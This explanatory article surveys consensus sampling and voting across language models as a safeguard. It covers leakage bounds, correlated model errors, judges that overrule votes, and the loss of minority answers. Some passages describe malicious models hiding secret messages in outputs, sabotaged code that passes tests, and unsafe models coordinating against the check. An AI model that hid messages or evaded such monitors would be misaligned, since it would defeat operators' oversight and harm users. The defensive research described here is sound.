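Z can be far smaller for long answers, because slight differences between models add up. A fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time have an overlap of 87% over 64 flips, 11% over 6,400 and less than one in a million over 64,000. Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation and cite earlier experiments in which even models trained in the same way had low overlap. They add that language models adapt to what they have already written. Once the first half of a text follows one punctuation style, both models will probably continue it, so their overlap needn't shrink as fast as the coins' does. Overlap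 is higher for short, constrained answers such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

They tested consensus sampling on 30 prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model that generates images. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in each picture. A source picked at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test confirms that the algorithm does what the formulas predict. But the two ordinary sources overlapped completely because they were the same model, so the test doesn't show how often the algorithm would abstain with models from different companies.

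The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up with use. A limit of one in 100,000 still allows ten harmful answers in a million on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, which is two bits when R is 3. The credit card number takes 67 bits, so a malicious model would need at least 34 answers to leak it. If every model gives the same harmful answer to a prompt, the system is as likely to accept it as any other answer they agree on.

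### Does the argument about the lone genius hold?

Kalai and colleagues regard the loss of unique or seemingly better answers as unavoidable, because the lone "genius" model could be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. They say it looked like the most elegant option at the time, but it later turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

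In the table of acceptance chances, an answer to which three models give probabilities of 0.3, 0.001 and 0.001 has a 1% chance of acceptance whether it is a brilliant idea or concealed sabotage, because the rule uses only those three numbers. The proof that no rule can improve on the trade-off also assumes that a rule can use only the models' probabilities.

Operators sometimes have information beyond the three numbers. Suppose only one of the models can prove a theorem, and a proof checker accepts its proof. The theorem is then true even if the model is malicious, so rejecting the proof doesn't prevent a false result. Where a verifier exists, operators concerned only with correctness can accept the answers it verifies without requiring the models to agree, and so avoid losing unusual correct ones.

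The argument still holds for harms that the verifier doesn't check. A valid proof can carry a secret message in its choice of symbols, and a program can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability that no test triggers. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the message, but a bank that installs a single model's code because it passed the tests is exposed to sabotage that the tests were not designed to find. Inspecting the code more closely may not help either, because some of these vulnerabilities are provably hard to find that way.

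Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to keep some of the good ideas that only one model has. A small model, probably too limited to hide anything, would write the final answer, while larger models would give it short hints and check the result. For a theorem, the ideal would be to sample answers from the small model and keep only valid proofs, but it would rarely find one without hints. With hints, the idea could come from a single large model, though the small model would still write the proof. They propose this as a direction for research and haven't tested it, and a hint could mislead the small model.

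### A version that always answers

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful and works poorly when the unsafe models coordinate. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. If it rejects R answers, it goes back to the ones that came closest to acceptance, adds up the k − s highest model probabilities for each, and returns the answer with the largest total.

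Both methods were tested on simulated groups of models. The safe models' probabilities came from three small Qwen models, and altered versions of these served as the unsafe models. The table gives the share of prompts with each outcome. The share for answers from unsafe models is 100% minus the shares for the other outcomes.

| Situation | Original: safe model's answer | Original: unsafe model's answer | Original: abstained | Reliable version: safe model's answer | Reliable version: unsafe model's answer |
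|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models coordinate | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

Cui and colleagues describe this as a fivefold increase in safety, but their measure counts an abstention as a failure. On average, users got an unsafe model's answer to 11.7% of prompts with the original method and 22.6% with the new one. But only about half of the original method's answers came from safe models, compared with 77% of the new one's. The original is better if a missing answer does no harm, and the new one is better if the user must have an answer. These percentages don't measure harm directly, because an unsafe model can give a harmless answer.

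The new version's limit on risk adds a term equal to the chance that all R attempts fail times the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. Cui and colleagues treat this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but the chance that all R attempts fail is the original method's abstention rate, which averaged 76% in their tests. Where models overlap little, the new version answers most prompts with its fallback, and the original guarantee doesn't cover those answers.

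### Different models often make the same mistake

The guarantee for consensus sampling requires at least s of the models to be safe on the given prompt, though they don't have to fail independently. If three models each give the same wrong dose 60% of the time, the system accepts that dose whenever it comes up. How well the method protects against ordinary mistakes therefore depends on how often different models make the same ones.

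Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On one, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

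Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test, but on average two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as two independent judges would be. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, but would have been right about 98% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. On another set of answer pairs, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single judge.

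Hossain and colleagues summarise the lost information as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models had a ρ of 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models, with a ρ of 0.21, were worth 3.5. The formula measures how much independent evidence the judges provide and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

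Models' errors overlap partly because some questions are hard. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that if two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more than a simple calculation of chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. The measured overlap also depends on the grading method. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions. Among the questions that at least one model missed, the share that most models missed was 47% under one scoring method and 14% under another. These objections affect claims about how alike the models are, but they don't help the operator, because a vote fails when most models get a question wrong, whatever the reason.

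Software engineers have studied shared failures for decades, because safety-critical systems sometimes run several versions of a program and take a vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible trios never failed. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to read.

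Using different models works better than sampling one model repeatedly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%.

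A vote across models can still be worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer to about one question in seven. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

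All these studies count ordinary mistakes, whereas Kalai and colleagues designed their method mainly to prevent deliberate harm. Two models can share a misconception because they learned from the same web pages, but they are unlikely to hide the same secret message by coincidence. The studies therefore give a strong reason not to treat agreement as proof that an answer is correct, but a weaker reason not to use consensus sampling against sabotage.

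An operator can't rely on company names to find models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by measuring how much better a program compressed two models' answers together than separately, after removing the effect of which characters each model used. The most different pairs on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers were not associated with a similar reduction. They haven't tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a vote more accurate.

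Mixing strong and weak models is another option. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open ones. A vote among six leading models and five small ones was the most accurate on the safety pairs, at 71.3%, but the three leading models alone did better on the standard test.

Even very different models fail together if they rely on the same bad evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that three models reading one corrupted stream of data provide no structural protection against the corruption. Similarly, if a medical assistant gives three models the same retrieved document and that document has the wrong dose, all three will probably repeat the error, and consensus sampling will accept it. To guard against this, the operator would have to use separate sources as well as different models.

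## Counting the correct answers a vote discards and deciding when to overrule it

When samples or models agree on a wrong answer, the right one is sometimes among the answers they outvoted. An operator who notices this may want to overrule some votes, but overruling causes errors too. A rescue replaces a wrong voted answer with a right one, and a regression replaces a right voted answer with a wrong one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang use simple accounting:

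change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of cases

Suppose a vote answers 100 questions and a second method changes ten of the answers. Five changes correct a wrong answer (rescues), three replace a right answer with a wrong one (regressions), and two replace one wrong answer with another. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but three users lose a right answer the vote would have given them.

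Many claims about overruling votes include only the share of outvoted correct answers that a method recovers. That figure means little without the regressions, which are the correct winning answers that the method discards. A rule that always returned the least common answer would recover nearly every correct answer that only one sample had found, but it would also discard nearly every correct answer that had won.

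### What five votes did to two small models

We can use the same accounting to test whether voting is worthwhile at all, with the greedy answer as the baseline. Yang and colleagues did this for Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, two models with at most about a billion parameters. They compared one greedy answer with a vote of five samples on 200 problems from each of two mathematics tests, running each model both at 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

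| Model and test | Greedy accuracy | Vote accuracy | Wrong greedy answers the vote corrected | Right greedy answers the vote spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit, GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, 16-bit, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit, GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit, MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
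| Qwen, 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma, 16-bit, MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit, MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The last two columns are shares of all 200 problems. Voting raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but in every setting it also spoiled right answers, on 3% to 10.5% of problems. For 16-bit Qwen on GSM8K, voting corrected 24 answers and spoiled 21, a net gain of 1.5 points.

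Voting lowered accuracy in only one setting, and that result is weaker evidence than it looks. Voting spoiled 14 correct answers and fixed eight wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by three points. If a vote were equally likely to spoil or fix an answer, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. Yang and colleagues generated each set of answers only once, and they say the first experiment they would add is a repeat of this setting.

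In 80% to 90% of the losses, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. How useful such a weak winner is as a warning sign depends on how often a model produces one. With 16-bit Gemma, 47% of all prompts had a weak winner, so the warning helps identify the riskier prompts. With 4-bit Qwen, the figure was 84%, so the warning applies to too many prompts to be much help.

In 42% to 67% of the losses, the right answer was among the five samples but lost the vote. In the rest, no sample matched the right greedy answer, so a better way of choosing among the samples would not have helped. If an operator kept the greedy answer as a sixth candidate, the right answer would have been available in all of these cases, though the system would still need a way to identify it.

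A perfect rule for choosing between the greedy answer and the vote would beat voting by exactly the share of answers that voting spoils. Yang and colleagues tried to approximate this with simple rules based on the model's confidence in its greedy answer and, in some versions, on features of the prompt such as its length. The best rules skipped between 45% and 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, so they saved a lot of computation but did not recover the spoiled answers. The 98% is uncertain, because its margin of error extends down to between 76% and 86%, depending on the model.

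These models got most of the problems wrong, so the rates may not apply to leading models. Yang and colleagues expect voting to lose fewer correct answers when the vote is larger or when small models are trained to reason, but they haven't tested either.

### How often the right answer is among the samples

Ma and Zhang tested stronger models with a larger vote. They gave 150 problems from five recent mathematics competitions to three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. A better method of choosing among those samples could therefore add at most 9.3 points.

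When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer in 43% of cases (margin of error 32% to 56%). In the rest, the vote had no correct answer to discard, so counting every wrong vote as a discarded correct answer would overstate the loss by a factor of more than two.

The share of correct answers that a vote discards depends on the kind of question. On the multiple-choice test of Colombian law, at least one model was right on nearly every question, but with so few options, some of the right answers could have been lucky guesses. A judge would have trouble picking out a lucky guess, because the reasoning behind it gives no good grounds to prefer it. Competition problems with open answers give a better idea of how many right answers a vote discards.

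These figures also show that a method that overrules votes can gain accuracy only if it rarely overrules a correct one. For every 100 questions, the vote is right on 78 and discards a correct answer on about nine. A method that recovers 40% of the discarded answers gains 3.7 questions, but it loses that gain if it replaces 4.7% of the correct votes with wrong answers.

### More reasoning, running code or asking another model

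Ma and Zhang compared three kinds of additional responses for overruling a vote: further reasoning by the same model, programs that the same model wrote and a computer ran, and reasoning by a second model. For each kind, they generated eight responses and replaced the voted answer only if a minimum number of the eight agreed on a different one. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each figure for the second model is an average over three pairs of models.

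| Source of the eight responses | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate second model | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| Less accurate second model | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and no answer reached five in another 60%. We would expect this if the new responses tend to make the same mistakes as the old ones.

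Executed programs did better. The model had to write Python code that computed the answer, for example by searching through every possibility, and a program that only printed a number didn't count. Requiring six of the eight to agree produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions per 100 cases. Lowering the requirement to five produced 2.81 rescues but also 0.67 regressions.

The absence of regressions is encouraging but rests on few cases. At six of eight, the programs changed about 18 of the 450 combinations of model and question. Even if 15% of such changes were regressions, a set of 18 independent changes would contain none about one time in twenty. The cases also overlap, because different models can get the same question wrong.

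In a small side experiment, Ma and Zhang took programs written by gpt-oss-20b and either ran them or asked the model to predict what they would print. Running them changed 15 votes on five questions and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions changed no votes. This suggests that running the code provided information the model could not reliably work out by itself.

Running a program shows what the code computes but not whether the code fits the problem, so it is still not a full verifier. The program also has to produce a usable result, and for 40% of the wrong votes, fewer than six of the eight programs did. Competition mathematics suits this method unusually well because a computer can often search for the answer, but no program can compute in the same way whether a patient should see a specialist.

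Accuracy rose most when the second model was more accurate than the first, but no combination clearly beat the stronger model alone. Using eight responses from Qwen3-30B to correct R1-8B's votes raised accuracy by 14 points to 83.6%, while a vote on those eight responses alone was right 84.0% of the time. The 16 extra samples needed to combine the models brought no benefit. A weaker second model tended to make results worse unless the rule required strong agreement. Before building a system to correct a weak model's votes, an operator should test whether a better model could answer the questions on its own.

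### Judges that compare the reasoning

A judge model can read the reasoning behind each answer, which a vote ignores, and choose the answer with the best support. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) applies this approach to a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land's system produced up to 29 solutions per puzzle with several models, some working from text, some from images and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the solutions together, and each copy named the two it judged most likely to be right.

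On one puzzle, twelve solutions gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. A judge identified that most solutions had found the same basic rule, stamping a pattern at certain points, but that the examples didn't show what happens when a stamp crosses the edge of the grid. It used its two guesses to cover both possibilities. A vote can't identify the source of a disagreement in this way. However, the example is more favourable to judges than most real uses would be, because a chatbot that must return one answer can't cover both possibilities.

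Over 167 test grids, the judges solved seven more than a vote that submitted the two most common solutions. This is a net gain, and Land doesn't report how many grids the vote solved but the judges missed. In another 17 cases, a correct solution was available but the judges didn't choose it, in several cases because they favoured the majority's interpretation. One puzzle's examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that block it. The judges followed the many solutions that ignored the walls and dismissed as outliers the few that accounted for them. Judging made up only 13% of the total cost, far less than generating the solutions.

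Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, ran four agents with different instructions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and had a judge model compare their reasoning and choose among their answers. When one agent was right but other agents agreed on a wrong answer, the judge chose the right answer 22% of the time with DeepSeek V3.2 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for two other models were in between.

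Those rates are mostly no better than chance, because the judges favoured the majority answer. A lone right answer had lost either to three matching answers or to two matching answers and a different fourth one, so the judge had only two or three distinct answers to choose from. Picking one at random would recover the right answer half or a third of the time. Favouring the majority is still reasonable if it keeps the judges from overturning correct votes.

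Kankariya and Arık describe the recoveries as a "net accuracy gain" of 2.1 to 2.4 points, but they divide recoveries by the number of questions without subtracting regressions. Their other results for Gemini 3 Flash allow a rough estimate of the regressions. At least one agent was right on 1,199 questions, but the final answer was right on only 995, so the judge missed 204 right answers. Of these, 114 had been outvoted, and about 31 came from questions where all four agents disagreed. In the remaining 59 or so, the right answer had led or tied for the lead. By comparison, there were 56 recoveries. Some of the 59 were ties that a vote might also have lost, but the true net gain could still be far below two points.

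Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each solution into steps, merges steps that have nearly the same meaning, and arranges the result as a tree that forks where solutions differ. The judge compares solutions only at these forks, so it doesn't have to assess several long solutions as a whole. At each fork, it sees the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with the stronger evidence.

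On GSM8K, AgentAuditor recovered 65.4% of the outvoted correct answers and kept 97.3% of the correct majorities. On AMC, a set of harder competition problems, it recovered 81.8% and kept 91.7%. The majority was right on less than 20% of the AMC problems, so overturning 8.3% of those correct majorities loses fewer than two correct answers per 100 questions. On GSM8K, where the majority was right about 84% of the time, overturning only 2.7% would lose more than two. A method that overrules votes can therefore overturn a larger share of correct majorities on questions the model usually gets wrong, without losing more correct answers overall.

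AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four multi-agent systems and four tests. An ordinary judge that didn't use the tree was on average about half a point less accurate than the vote, so adding a judge doesn't always improve accuracy.

A judge may follow the crowd. If its input shows that five agents chose one branch and one chose another, it may prefer the popular branch even when the evidence for it is weaker. AgentAuditor trained its judge on forks with known right answers, including cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, so that popularity alone would not give away the answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used a similar mixture to train a model that reads several solutions and writes a final answer. The model outperformed both rule-based methods and selection by reward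 models, and it also worked on solutions from stronger models than those in its training data. The mixture matters because a judge trained only on cases where the majority was wrong could learn to distrust majorities in general.

A judge's results can also vary between sets of questions. In a further test by Ma and Zhang, the larger model gpt-oss-120b chose among the five most common answers from R1-8B. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions, which they had used while designing their methods.

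### Rankers and surprisingly popular answers

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when all voters are equally accurate and err independently, no rule that uses only their answers is right more often on average than a majority vote. For samples from a single model, this is a theoretical obstacle to overruling a vote by looking only at the answers, which would be cheaper than running programs or reading long solutions.

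One source is the accuracy of each voter, which helps when the answers come from different models. For a question with K options, the best weight for a model with accuracy x is:

weight = ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better model outvotes five of the weaker ones. In an ordinary vote, the five would win 5 to 1.

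A ranker uses several clues at once and learns from questions with known answers how much each one matters. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* gives an example in which a model answered 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King received 47 votes and Dean Koontz, the right answer, received 42. The ranker, called RISC, gives each answer a score based on five features:

- the length of the answer
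- its number of votes as a fraction of the winner's (42/47, or 0.89, for Koontz)
- how close its meaning is to the average meaning of all the answers
- whether any step in the reasoning strays from the subject of the other steps
- how often separate samples with that answer go through similar intermediate steps

In the example, King has more votes and is closer to the average meaning, so a ranker would have to rely mainly on the reasoning to choose Koontz. A more sophisticated similarity measure would not help here if the rule still preferred the most typical answer.

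With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, RISC improved on voting's accuracy by a relative 6.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, and 8.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Voting answered only about a third of the PopQA questions correctly, so the gain there was roughly two percentage points. On MATH-500, the relative improvement was 3.6%. Rankers trained on either set of factual questions worked fairly well on the other but much worse on mathematics, so an operator would need labelled questions from the intended use. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* reports that even a ranker trained on the right subject missed many correct answers among the samples.

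Another rule, which Prelec and colleagues proposed for human crowds in 2017, chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule then chooses the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most.

Suppose we ask 100 people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes, and they expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40 know that the capital is Canberra, but they also know that many people make this mistake, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 82% for yes and 18% for no. "No" actually gets 40%, so it is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it, even though it lost the vote. The rule works because those who know the right answer also know about the common mistake.

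Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models. Instead of asking for predictions, they used many other questions to estimate how often one model gives each answer, given another model's answer. This requires no answer key. They proved that, in this setting, the rule gives the right answer an average lead over the alternatives no larger than a majority vote does. They attribute this to capable models having fewer of the systematic biases that the rule exploits in human crowds.

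How they estimate the predictions may also matter. In the Sydney example, the useful information comes from people who know about one particular misconception. Statistics about how two models agree over thousands of questions can't show that this question invites that misconception. An operator could ask each model directly what others would answer. That is closer to the original rule, but the proof doesn't cover it. Ai and colleagues instead propose an inverse form of the rule that uses the same statistics differently, and it did better than majority voting in their experiments.

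### When to accept, check or escalate

An operator can combine these results into a routine that treats votes differently according to how decisive they are. For every prompt, the routine first logs the vote counts of the winner and runner-up, the number of distinct answers, and whether the greedy answer matched the winner. A system that votes already has most of this information.

The next step is to collect some prompts with known answers and sort them by the winner's share of the vote. For each group, the operator counts how often the vote was right and, when it was wrong, how often the right answer was among the samples. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts with 16 samples each gives these results:

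| Votes for the winner | Prompts | Vote right | Vote wrong, right answer present | Vote wrong, right answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 16 | 700 | 665 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 to 12 | 200 | 130 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Suppose also that a judge recovers 40% of the outvoted right answers and spoils 5% of the right votes in every group. Reviewing every prompt would produce 28 rescues and 41 regressions, lowering accuracy from 82.0% to 80.7%. Reviewing only the prompts where the winner had 12 votes or fewer would produce 26 rescues and about eight regressions, raising accuracy to 83.8%. A real judge would probably spoil fewer of the near-unanimous votes, but reviewing them would still gain almost nothing.

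In this example, the operator should accept the votes in the top row without further checks, because any other method of choosing among the samples could correct at most five of the 35 errors there. If those errors are too dangerous to accept, the operator needs a different source of answers for the whole group.

Tests on the same kind of prompt have to determine how much agreement is enough to accept a vote. Land's system stopped early on 37 grids because the first eight solutions largely agreed, and it was right on 36 of them. Kankariya and Arık found that, with Gemini 3 Flash, all four agents agreed on 1,217 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but the final answer was right on only 52.4% of these.

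Checking is most useful in the middle row, because the right answer is present in more than half of the wrong votes. A verifier is the best choice if one exists, followed by executed programs for problems a computer can work out. A judge or ranker is an option for other tasks if it has produced more rescues than regressions on similar prompts. The operator should test this on enough right votes to notice any damage. A method has to leave 59 right votes in a row unspoiled before the operator can be 95% confident that it spoils fewer than 5% of right votes.

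In the bottom row, the right answer is usually missing, and even after the judge's review only about 34 of the 100 answers would be right. The operator should send these prompts to a stronger model or a person, or have the system abstain.

Drawing more samples instead can make matters worse. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves an upper limit on the chance that a vote returns the right answer when a wrong one is more probable:

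chance ≤ e^(−N(√w − √r)²)

Here N is the number of samples, w is the probability of the wrong answer and r is the probability of the right one. If w is 40% and r is 30%, the limit is 89% for 16 samples, 49% for 100 and 6% for 400. The extra samples would turn a narrow, visibly doubtful win for the wrong answer into a decisive one, which the routine might then accept.

The experiments on overruling the vote measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful. An operator who introduced voting to exclude rare harm should therefore also count the cases where overruling replaces a harmless answer with a harmful one. A judge that can pick out a lone correct answer can also pick out a lone harmful one, especially if the harmful answer is well argued. One precaution is to run a separate safety check on every replacement and keep the voted answer if the replacement fails.

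## Keeping new ideas and minority views

Counting rescues and regressions requires a known right answer for every test question, and many questions people ask a model don't have one. If someone asks for a bakery name or whether to take a job abroad, an outvoted reply is neither an error nor a lost correct answer. An operator can measure how much the sampled replies differ, but it is harder to find out whether the unusual ones are worth keeping.

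### "Should I buy a horse?"

Ahmed and Elafifi found that voting by meaning helped on mathematics but hardly at all on open-ended prompts. They designed their test to compare different kinds of questions. Of its 250 prompts, 120 are open-ended requests for ideas, creative writing or general advice, 80 have an accepted answer that takes a sentence or more to express, and 50 are mathematics problems. They drew up to 64 samples per prompt from three small assistants. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored the written answers from 1 to 10.

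| Model | Mathematics: one sample, vote | Open-ended: one sample, vote | Answers in prose: one sample, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59%, 74% | 7.62, 7.91 | 6.36, 6.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23%, 52% | 7.83, 8.12 | 5.79, 5.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19%, 29% | 7.92, 8.10 | 6.21, 6.54 |

The figures are averages over two runs. Each voted figure is the best result from the six sample counts tested, which makes voting look slightly better than it is. In the most closely analysed run, which used Qwen, the open-ended gain was distinguishable from chance only at 64 samples, and the gain on prose answers was not distinguishable from chance at any sample count.

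When Ahmed and Elafifi asked Qwen "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 samples opened with the same framing and varied only in the factors they listed. The largest group contained 98% of the samples. Across the 120 open-ended prompts, the median share in the largest group was 97%.

In the raw version of the same model, the largest group contained 38% of the samples on the median prompt. Ahmed and Elafifi report using eight samples per prompt to compare the two versions, but eight samples can't produce a median of 97%, so the small assistant's figure probably comes from the 64-sample run. That makes the comparison less exact, though it can hardly explain so wide a gap. On the 20 prompts they tried with a 7-billion-parameter assistant from the same family, it was as uniform as the smaller one, so size probably isn't the cause.

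The raw model may still have the variety, but when Ahmed and Elafifi voted over its answers instead of the assistant's, picking the most typical answer, the result scored lower than a single sample from the assistant. The raw model's answers were up to 2.2 points worse on average, although some of that gap may reflect their lack of formatting. Raising the assistant's temperature to 1.5 made its samples more varied but lowered the score of a single sample by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only 0.17 points, for a net loss of 0.64.

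Where training has already narrowed the answers this much, a vote removes little more variety. If 97% of samples give much the same answer, then 97% of users would get that answer from a single sample anyway.

The loss may be larger than these figures suggest. The method compares whole responses, so it groups samples that share a template even if they differ in substance. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how alike the content is. Two answers could both call a horse a major commitment, list the same costs, and end with opposite advice. Embedding models are poor at distinguishing a statement from its negation, so the method might well put both answers in the same group. As with doses, the operator can extract the recommendation from each sample and count the recommendations separately.

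### How training narrows the answers

The narrowing comes partly from the human ratings that developers use to train assistants. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding that raters tend to favour answers to which a raw model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

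A small bias toward familiar answers can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly gives the familiar answer a slightly higher score, and a system trained to get the highest score may then give that answer nearly every time. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only measures the bias more precisely.

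Models do not always narrow the range of answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that after training on example answers, some models gave less varied answers than the examples and others gave more varied ones, depending on the model and the data. Operators therefore have to measure how varied the answers are from the model they use.

Raising the temperature may not reverse severe narrowing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used prompts that ideally called for choosing evenly among several options. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the gap between two options' raw scores exceeded 14, which makes the higher-scoring option over a million times as likely as the other (e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million). A temperature of 2 reduces a gap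 of 14 to 7, which still leaves the higher-scoring option about 1,100 times as likely.

Different companies' models also tend towards the same ideas, but researchers disagree about how strongly. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

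Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Of the 617 answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore accept that the answers are concentrated, but describe them as one dominant idea with many rare ones rather than two groups. They also found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the original example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

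Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how *Artificial Hivemind* measured sameness. The paper counted two answers as convergent if the similarity of their embeddings exceeded a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded the main threshold of 0.8, because both answers responded to the same prompt. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Neither study asked people to write metaphors for comparison, and most people could well choose a river too.

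This dispute matters for voting because a vote can only discard alternatives that the model still produces. If one model's samples had the same mix as the 617 answers, 15% of users would get a metaphor other than a river from a single sample, but at most 2.7% would after a vote among five samples. That is a much bigger loss of variety than in the horse example, although nobody has shown that the other metaphors were better.

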